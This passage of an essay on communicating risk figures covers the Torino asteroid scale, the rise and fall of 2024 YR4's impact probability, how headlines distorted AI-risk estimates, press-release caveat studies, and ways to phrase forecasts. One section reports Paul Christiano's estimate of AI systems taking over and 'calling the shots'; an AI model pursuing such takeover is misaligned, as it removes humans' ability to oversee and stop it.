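| 0 | Events having no likely consequences | No hazard |
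| 1 | Events meriting careful monitoring | Normal |
| 2–4 | Events meriting concern | Meriting attention by astronomers |
| 5–7 | Threatening events | Threatening |
| 8–10 | Certain collisions | Certain collisions |

The old heading for levels 2 to 4 didn't say who should be concerned, so newspaper readers could assume it meant them. The new heading names astronomers, who can respond by taking more measurements. The revised descriptions of the lower levels also state that new observations will probably move the asteroid to level 0. Under the level 3 description, the public and officials should pay attention only if the encounter is less than ten years away.

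### Why the probability for 2024 YR4 rose before it fell

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across and might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. A month after the discovery, the estimated chance of impact passed 1%, which put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale and triggered a warning to governments. NASA's estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025, a record for an object of that size or larger. It was 1.5% the next day, below 0.3% within three days and 0.004% by 24 February.

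Such a rise and collapse is normal. After a few weeks of observations, astronomers know an asteroid's path well but its speed along the path less well. Over eight years, a tiny error in speed grows into a large error in position. On the day of the encounter, the asteroid could be anywhere along a thin ribbon of space that may be more than a million kilometres long. The Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, covers a small part of it. If every position on the ribbon is equally likely, the chance of a collision is roughly the Earth's width divided by the ribbon's length.

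Each new measurement shortens the ribbon of the asteroid's possible positions. As long as the Earth remains on the ribbon, it takes up a larger share of it, so the probability of impact rises. That probability drops to zero once measurements rule out the part of the ribbon where the Earth is, or keeps rising to 100% if the asteroid is on course to hit.

The probability can be likely to rise at the next measurement even though a forecaster's expected revision should be zero, because a rare large fall balances the frequent small rises. Suppose the Earth covers 1% of the ribbon, and tomorrow's measurement will remove a tenth of it. There is a 90% chance that the Earth's part survives and the probability rises to 1.11%, and a 10% chance that it falls to zero. The average of tomorrow's figures, 0.9 × 1.11% + 0.1 × 0%, is still 1%. Eleven such rises in a row would take the figure from 1% to 3.2%,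 and the chance of a run that long is 31%. Astronomers who saw 2024 YR4 pass 1% therefore had no reason to be surprised when it reached 3.1%, or to expect it to reach 6% next.

The agencies explained this before it happened. At the end of January, NASA said that earlier asteroids had risen on its risk list and then dropped off it, and the European Space Agency (ESA) told the public that the probability of impact often rises at first and then quickly falls to zero.

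Many news articles included the explanation, usually some way below a headline about the latest increase. Headlines reporting 1%, then 2%, then 3% look like a trend, which readers expect to continue. Reporting the Torino level would have been calmer, because it stayed at 3 while the percentage nearly tripled, but an unchanged level gave journalists nothing new to report.

Newspapers also called 2024 YR4 a "city killer", which describes what an asteroid of that size could do to a city underneath it. Much of the band where it might have landed, from the eastern Pacific across Africa to South Asia, was ocean or thinly populated land. The chance that it would destroy a city was therefore well below the 3.1% chance that it would hit Earth, but the nickname made 3.1% sound like the chance of a city being destroyed.

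### What AI estimates lack

Journalists could look up the current probability that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. NASA and ESA each published an estimate for an impact on the same date, revised it as observations came in, and made clear that the latest figure replaced the previous one. No organization does this for extinction from AI, so reporters have nowhere to check which estimates are out of date. Hinton's 10–20% can be quoted for years alongside Hubinger's "more than 10%", although the two men may have different events and periods in mind.

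The physical model matters even more. NASA and ESA calculated separately, but they used shared observations and the same laws of motion, and their estimates peaked at 3.1% and 2.8%. Further observations then made both estimates more accurate. By contrast, the AI experts in the persuasion tournament still disagreed widely after months of argument.

Intelligence analysts have no physical model of an invasion either, but their work shows that the other features don't require one. The American standards require analysts to name their sources, state any assumption a judgement depends on, and explain how the judgement differs from the last one they published. Researchers who estimate the risk from AI could adopt these rules without learning anything more about AI. AIRO already comes fairly close, with one institute, a defined catastrophe and weekly updates, but it has no official standing and its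 forecasts are still judgements. A Torino scale for AI would be premature, because the original's reassuring wording is justified only by a long record of asteroids missing Earth, and AI has no comparable record.

### A "high risk" of AI takeover

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation two months earlier, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes what Christiano called the most important sentence, which said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "calling the shots", with people no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover could also leave people alive. In the sentence and his explanation of it, Christiano specified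 the event and the time horizon but gave no probability or condition.

None of the official tables includes "high risk", because they grade only likelihood, and "risk" usually covers the harm as well. A 5% chance that a dam above a town will collapse is a high risk, even though the collapse is unlikely.

Christiano found it hard to say what "high" meant. He told the audience that if AI development continues as rapidly as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would slow development, which would lower the chance, but he thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. A few days later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (transcript published as Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers go as fast as they can.

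On the American scale, a coin flip is a "roughly even chance" and 10% is "very unlikely". The two figures are compatible because the first covers three years at full speed, while the second covers one year and allows for some caution. If the hazard is constant, a 50% chance over three years means a 21% chance in the first year, which fits "significantly more than 10%". But someone who heard only "high risk" could have taken it to mean either phrase, much as Sherman Kent's colleagues read different odds into the same words.

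Journalists filled the gap in different ways. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, told *Newsweek*'s readers that AI "may try to take over" within three years, which drops "high" and includes attempts that fail. The headline of Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*, in *Forbes Australia*, called the three-year horizon a "three-year alarm bell". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, made "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" sound more exact than it was, though the article quotes the original words. Because the headline appeared in November, "next year" could also mean the calendar year 2027 instead of the next twelve months. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) did include the condition that AI companies fail to take "proactive steps", but a company could take many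 such steps and still develop AI as fast as possible.

Wells reported the lecture carefully, but the subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", went further than Christiano had. Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, and the most likely cause can have a probability well below 50%. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths. If the other causes kept their proportions relative to each other, a 21% chance of dying in an AI accident would be enough to make it the most likely cause.

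An American intelligence analyst would have had to reword Christiano's sentence before publishing it, choosing between "roughly even chance" and "very unlikely". To choose, the analyst would first have had to decide how many years the phrase covered and whether anyone was going to slow down.

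## Writing and maintaining a figure so that its assumptions travel with it

Paul Christiano's audience had to guess what he meant by "a high risk", although he gave the missing details elsewhere in the same lecture. Together they fit in one short sentence: if AI development continues as fast as possible, an AI takeover within three years is about a coin flip. Anyone who publishes a risk figure can put such details in the same sentence as the figure beforehand, and can maintain the figure once other people start repeating it. Experiments support a few of the practices below, but most are based on cases where something went wrong, or on reasoning alone.

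### Before publication

A council comparing the cost of repairing a dam with the risk of a collapse needs a number. Someone who wants legislators to take a danger seriously often doesn't, as the 2023 statement on extinction showed, and leaving the number out means nobody will mistake a guess for a calculation. But Valentine points out drawbacks to the alternatives: saying "a small but serious chance" gives up the estimate, a survey median isn't the speaker's own answer, and refusing to name a number while calling the risk far too high conveys hardly anything. All of this is reasoning rather than experimental evidence. Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues give slight support for using numbers, since a vague verbal hedge lowered trust in a statistic more than a numerical range did.

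Someone who does need a number should put the event, the horizon and the main condition in the same sentence. That makes it harder for a reporter to drop a qualifier, or to invent one, as SFist did with "without proper safeguards". In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues included "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" in the sentence that gave their 2027 forecast, but left it out of their title. Two days later, 凤凰网 kept the condition in its own sentence about the forecast, but left it out of its headline, which said that a super AI researcher might come next year. One article is weak evidence, but this is what one would expect if writers reuse whole sentences.

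The forecaster first has to decide what condition the forecast assumes, and the AI Futures Project was slow to do this. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not been clear whether they were forecasting when AI milestones would actually arrive, or when they would arrive if nobody slowed AI development. Their supplementary materials implied the first, while some of the forecasters assumed the second. They chose the second and edited the materials to match. By then the group had been publishing forecasts for sixteen months, so a reader can't be sure which condition applies to the earlier dates.

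Giving a figure for a second horizon shows how the forecaster spreads the risk over time. If Hubinger had added a figure for the next two years, readers could have told whether he thought the danger was constant or rising, and a British official would have had a better idea where to put it in a register of five-year risks. The argument for two horizons rests on reasoning alone, and Chaudhry and colleagues' flood experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because participants paid little attention to the period. But each participant saw only one period, and two side by side may be harder to overlook.

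A forecast date needs an interval and the name of its statistic, such as the median or the most likely year. In January 2026, newspapers overstated the delay in the AI Futures Project's forecast because the statistic wasn't named. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved back by about two years, while the most likely year was "not that different". A headline could therefore accurately report either a two-year delay or almost no change, provided that it named the statistic. The group's August update gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, which makes this mistake much harder to make.

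The forecaster should also make clear whether a number is a judgement or the output of a model. Brendan Halstead did this well in the August update. The group's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He published both pairs with his reasons, so a reader can see how much his judgement changed the forecast. When the source of a number is unclear, readers can mistake an assumption for a result, as a magazine did when it took Nicholas Stern's 0.1%, an input to a model, for a finding.

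The forecaster's last job is to write the headline and the social media post, because people copy these, and anyone else who writes them will usually have read less of the forecast. Several news reports repeated Hubinger's one sentence word for word, including its ambiguous "it". 凤凰网's article opens with Kokotajlo's post on X and states the condition on the forecast several paragraphs later.

### Whether journalists keep the qualifiers

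Two common objections to this are that journalists remove caveats whatever the source does, and that they ignore sources who are too careful. Researchers at Cardiff University tested both claims on health news, where a typical overstatement is that wine causes cancer when a study found only that people who drink more wine are more likely to get cancer.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, compared 996 press releases from universities and journals with 1,250 news stories based on them. Only about one relevant release in seven contained a caveat. If a release had a caveat about cause and effect, the odds that a resulting story had one were 9.5 times as high. Releases with caveats about health advice got coverage 48% of the time, compared with 56% for those without. Only 29 releases had such caveats,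 so the difference could easily be due to chance. Exaggeration did not reliably increase coverage. Releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than the others (34% against 53%), and those with exaggerated causal claims got more (66% against 49%), though the second difference could also be due to chance.

These are correlations, and they may arise because careful press offices deal with careful journalists. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For some releases they suggested a headline and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a correlation. For others they suggested a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control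 group got an irrelevant change of wording, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

In each cell of the table, the first number is for releases with the careful wording (or the suggestion of it) and the second is for the rest.

| | Grouped by what researchers suggested | Grouped by what the release said |
|---|---|---|
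| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% vs 52% | 60% vs 32% |
| Main claims in the news that matched the evidence | 62% vs 60% | 67% vs 39% |
| News stories with a statement about cause and effect | 15% vs 10% | 20% vs 0% |
| Coverage of releases with matching claims | 55% vs 55% | 58% vs 60% |
| Coverage of releases with a statement about cause and effect | 53% vs 56% | 66% vs 52% |

The middle column keeps the releases in their randomised groups, and the only clear improvement it shows is a small one in headlines. The test is insensitive because many press offices wrote careful releases without prompting and rejected 45 of the 111 statements the researchers proposed. The right-hand column shows what happened to the wording journalists actually saw, but it has the same weakness as the earlier study, because careful releases may differ from others in ways besides their wording.

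The objection that journalists strip out caveats is largely right. In the trial, even when a press release explained whether the study could show cause and effect, four in five news stories left the explanation out. But no story included an explanation when the release didn't, so a source who omits a caveat because journalists may cut it ensures that readers won't see it. The trial also gives some support for building the caution into the claim itself. When the release's main claim matched the evidence, two-thirds of the claims in the news did too, although this isn't a strict comparison, because many news claims matched even when the release's didn't.

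Readers can miss a caveat even when it is printed. *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, a study based on interviews, found that press officers cared whether a caveat was present but not necessarily where it appeared. Journalists have repeatedly said that the public is unlikely to read a whole article. Kokotajlo's remark in the *Guardian* that the delay was small had this problem. The press officers also used quotation marks for opinion and elaboration, but readers may not know this convention, so putting "10%" in quotation marks is a poor substitute for writing that it is one person's guess.

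The trial shows that careful wording can get into health news, but the effect on figures for extinction risk could be smaller. A reporter covering a medical study often relies on the press release, whereas Hubinger's figure came from a post that hundreds of outlets could interpret for themselves.

### Words inside the chart

People share charts as screenshots, without the surrounding text, so any essential word should be inside the image. METR's chart needs the word "human", because readers keep mistaking the human task times for the AI's own. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wished for "human" beside the task times. He put this misreading first in METR's list of clarifications in January 2026, and the questions and answers below the chart also begin with it, but someone looking at a screenshot sees neither. METR handled a later problem better by displaying a warning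 with the graph itself, since May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The support for putting a label inside the image is one case and some reasoning. Joslyn and Savelli's study of temperature forecasts is discouraging, because a key inside the picture made little difference. A label in the image will survive copying, but it may not change how people read it. Words alone worked much better in that study, so it seems sensible to state the estimate in words inside the image, such as "50% chance by January 2029", and to repeat them in the post that carries it.

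### After publication

A dated public history of forecasts lets reporters compare a new figure with the correct earlier one. The AI Futures Project published such a history in January 2026, after the newspapers had made their comparisons, and would have had less to reconstruct if it had kept one from the start. The history gives the source of most entries, lists some years as unknown because no record exists, and explains that a forecast of "2030" appears on the graph as the middle of 2030. Without these details, a reader could mistake a difference in rounding for a revised forecast.

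METR keeps a running log and used it on 3 March 2026 to report a mistake that affected its measurements. The page still offers the older version of the measurements beside the current one. METR also warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and names recent models it has not measured.

How a forecast is displayed matters as well as how it is described. The AI Futures Project's website labelled the forecast it showed by default as Lifland's, but the label didn't help reporters who came expecting the forecast of the better-known Kokotajlo, so the group changed the default. The general lesson is to start with the forecast of the person visitors came to read about. This change, too, was made only after reporters had been misled, and the evidence for it is a single case.

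Forecasters should announce early that revisions may go either way, so that readers don't take the first one for a retreat. NASA and ESA did so for the asteroid 2024 YR4 before its impact probability peaked, and many news articles included the explanation. A timetable may also help, because readers are less likely to see a revision that arrives on schedule as an admission of error. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter. The next update, which they named "Q2.5", slipped to the middle of August.

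Forecasters can also report how a forecast is doing before its date arrives. *AI 2027* contained many smaller predictions, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the same page raising the pace to about 75%. Readers learn more from "three-quarters as fast as the scenario" than from "2027 was wrong". But the forecasters were grading their own predictions, and the result depends on how they average them. Other methods gave figures from 58% to 84% in the February assessment, and the forecasters explained why they preferred the lower ones.

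Sorting reporting errors by type is more useful than complaining about each article. When the AI Futures Project did this in January 2026, it also learned which errors it had helped to cause, and so what to change on its website.

A correction at the source may not reach the people who need it. Kokotajlo and colleagues added to *AI 2027* their note about the most likely year on 22 November 2025, about six weeks before the mistaken articles appeared. Reporters who know a work by its title have little reason to reread its introduction, so a forecaster who announces a revision should repeat the old figure in the announcement and say which statistic it was.

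### Rewriting "20% chance of AI catastrophe"

Suppose a researcher tells a conference that there is a "20% chance of AI catastrophe". Listeners can't tell what she means, because "catastrophe" could be anything from a stock-market crash to extinction. When asked, she explains that she means AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, if governments do nothing to slow its development. The figure is her own guess. A writer who adds these details to the claim can test the new version by deleting its second half and checking which details remain.

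Her first attempt at a headline puts the number first:

> 20% chance AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 if nobody slows it, researcher guesses

The first eight words are "20% chance AI kills a tenth of humanity". They look complete, so somebody could repeat them without noticing that anything was missing. Marr tries another order:

> Researcher's guess: by 2050, a 20% chance AI kills a tenth of humanity if nobody slows it

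Cut in half, this headline reads "Researcher's guess: by 2050, a 20% chance AI". The event and the condition are missing, but nobody could mistake it for a complete claim, and anyone who wants to use it has to look up the rest. A short headline can't keep every qualifier when it is cut, so it helps to order the words in a way that makes the cut obvious.

For the press she writes two sentences:

> "If governments don't slow AI down, I'd guess there's a 20% chance that it kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and a 2% chance that it does so by the end of 2030. Colleagues I respect give estimates from 3% to 40% for 2050."

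Reporters often object that they can't quote long statements. The first sentence has 24 words and contains all five qualifiers, so a reporter can drop the second sentence without misleading anyone about what the 20% means. The condition comes first because it names what "it" refers to in "it kills", so a reporter who cuts the condition has to repair the sentence. An editor can still write "[AI] kills", but the brackets show that somebody has altered the quotation.

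A minister needs more, and Marr drafts this paragraph:

> Ines Marr guesses that if governments don't slow AI development, there is a 20% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and a 2% chance that it does so by the end of 2030. She did not use a model, and her colleagues' figures for 2050 run from 3% to 40%. She thinks a slowdown is as likely as not and would cut the 2050 risk to 8%, which makes her overall 2050 figure 14%. Her figures date from December 2026 and replace those she gave in March. She will review them in June.

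The overall figure is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 8% = 14%. The table shows what happens to each version when someone deletes its second half.

| Version | What survives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | "20% chance" | The event, which was vague anyway |
| Headline, number first | Number and event | Horizon, condition, method, whose estimate |
| Headline, source first | Number, horizon, method, whose estimate | Event and condition |
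| Press quotation | Number and all five qualifiers | The 2030 figure and the range |
| Minister's paragraph | Number, all five qualifiers, the 2030 figure and the range | Risk with a slowdown, overall figure, dates |

The minister's paragraph fails the test because the 8% is in the half that is lost, and a minister deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know how much difference it would make. Marr should say in the first sentence that the estimate is 20% if governments don't slow AI development and 8% if they do. The 2030 figure can go later, unless the minister's department is planning only for the next few years.

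No experiment supports this exact procedure. It follows from how people shortened Hubinger's post, and a writer can do it in a few minutes.

### Questions for someone who receives a figure

Journalists and officials often receive a figure as bare as Marr's original claim. They can ask:

- What exactly would happen, and does the figure include outcomes in which people survive?
- When does the period begin and end?
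- What does the figure assume that governments and companies will do? What would it be without that assumption?
- Is it a person's judgement, the output of a model, or an assumption that someone fed into a model?
- Whose estimate is it, and is that person speaking for an employer? If it comes from a survey, how many people answered this particular question?
- If it is a date, is it the most likely year, the median or the early end of a range?
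- Is there a newer figure? If the story is about a change, do the old and new figures use the same event, statistic and condition?
- For an official: how high or low would the figure have to be to change the decision?

Asking the second question would have shown *Fortune* that seven months of Yoshua Bengio's ten years had already passed, and asking the fourth would have kept Stern's assumption out of *The Atlantic*. A reporter on a deadline won't ask all eight questions, but one with time for a single message could send the forecaster the draft headline. Some of the worst mistakes about Hubinger's figure were in headlines, even where the articles were correct.

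### Attention and accuracy

A bold title can win an audience that a careful one might not. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, millions of people have read, watched or heard the *AI 2027* forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also thought the name had made people focus on the date more than the team had expected. He considered this partly good, because many readers came away believing that very capable AI could arrive soon, as the team intended. Others fixated on exactly 2027, or were annoyed to learn it wasn't the forecasters' median.

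It is hard to know how many of those readers a more careful title would have lost. The Cardiff studies don't settle this because they mainly measured whether a press release got any coverage, and a bold title might still bring a much larger audience to a story that newspapers would have covered anyway. But the title was only one reason for the scenario's success. Lifland gives much of the credit to Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and a story can be engaging without a misleading year in its title.

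A bold title helps a group immediately but can cause problems later, some of them for other people. The AI Futures Project had to add a note to its scenario, write a long correction and redesign a web page. If there is no intelligence explosion in 2027, other forecasters will also find it harder to get people to listen. A group that believes it has only a year to persuade governments might reasonably accept those problems, which may be why the November update has the confident title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

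But that title could have been accurate and still drawn attention. "Unless We Slow Down, Superhuman AI Researchers Will Likely Arrive in 2027" is one word longer and hardly less alarming. It includes the condition, which Lifland and colleagues most wanted readers to act on, as well as the word "likely" and the milestone that the forecasters actually expected in 2027.
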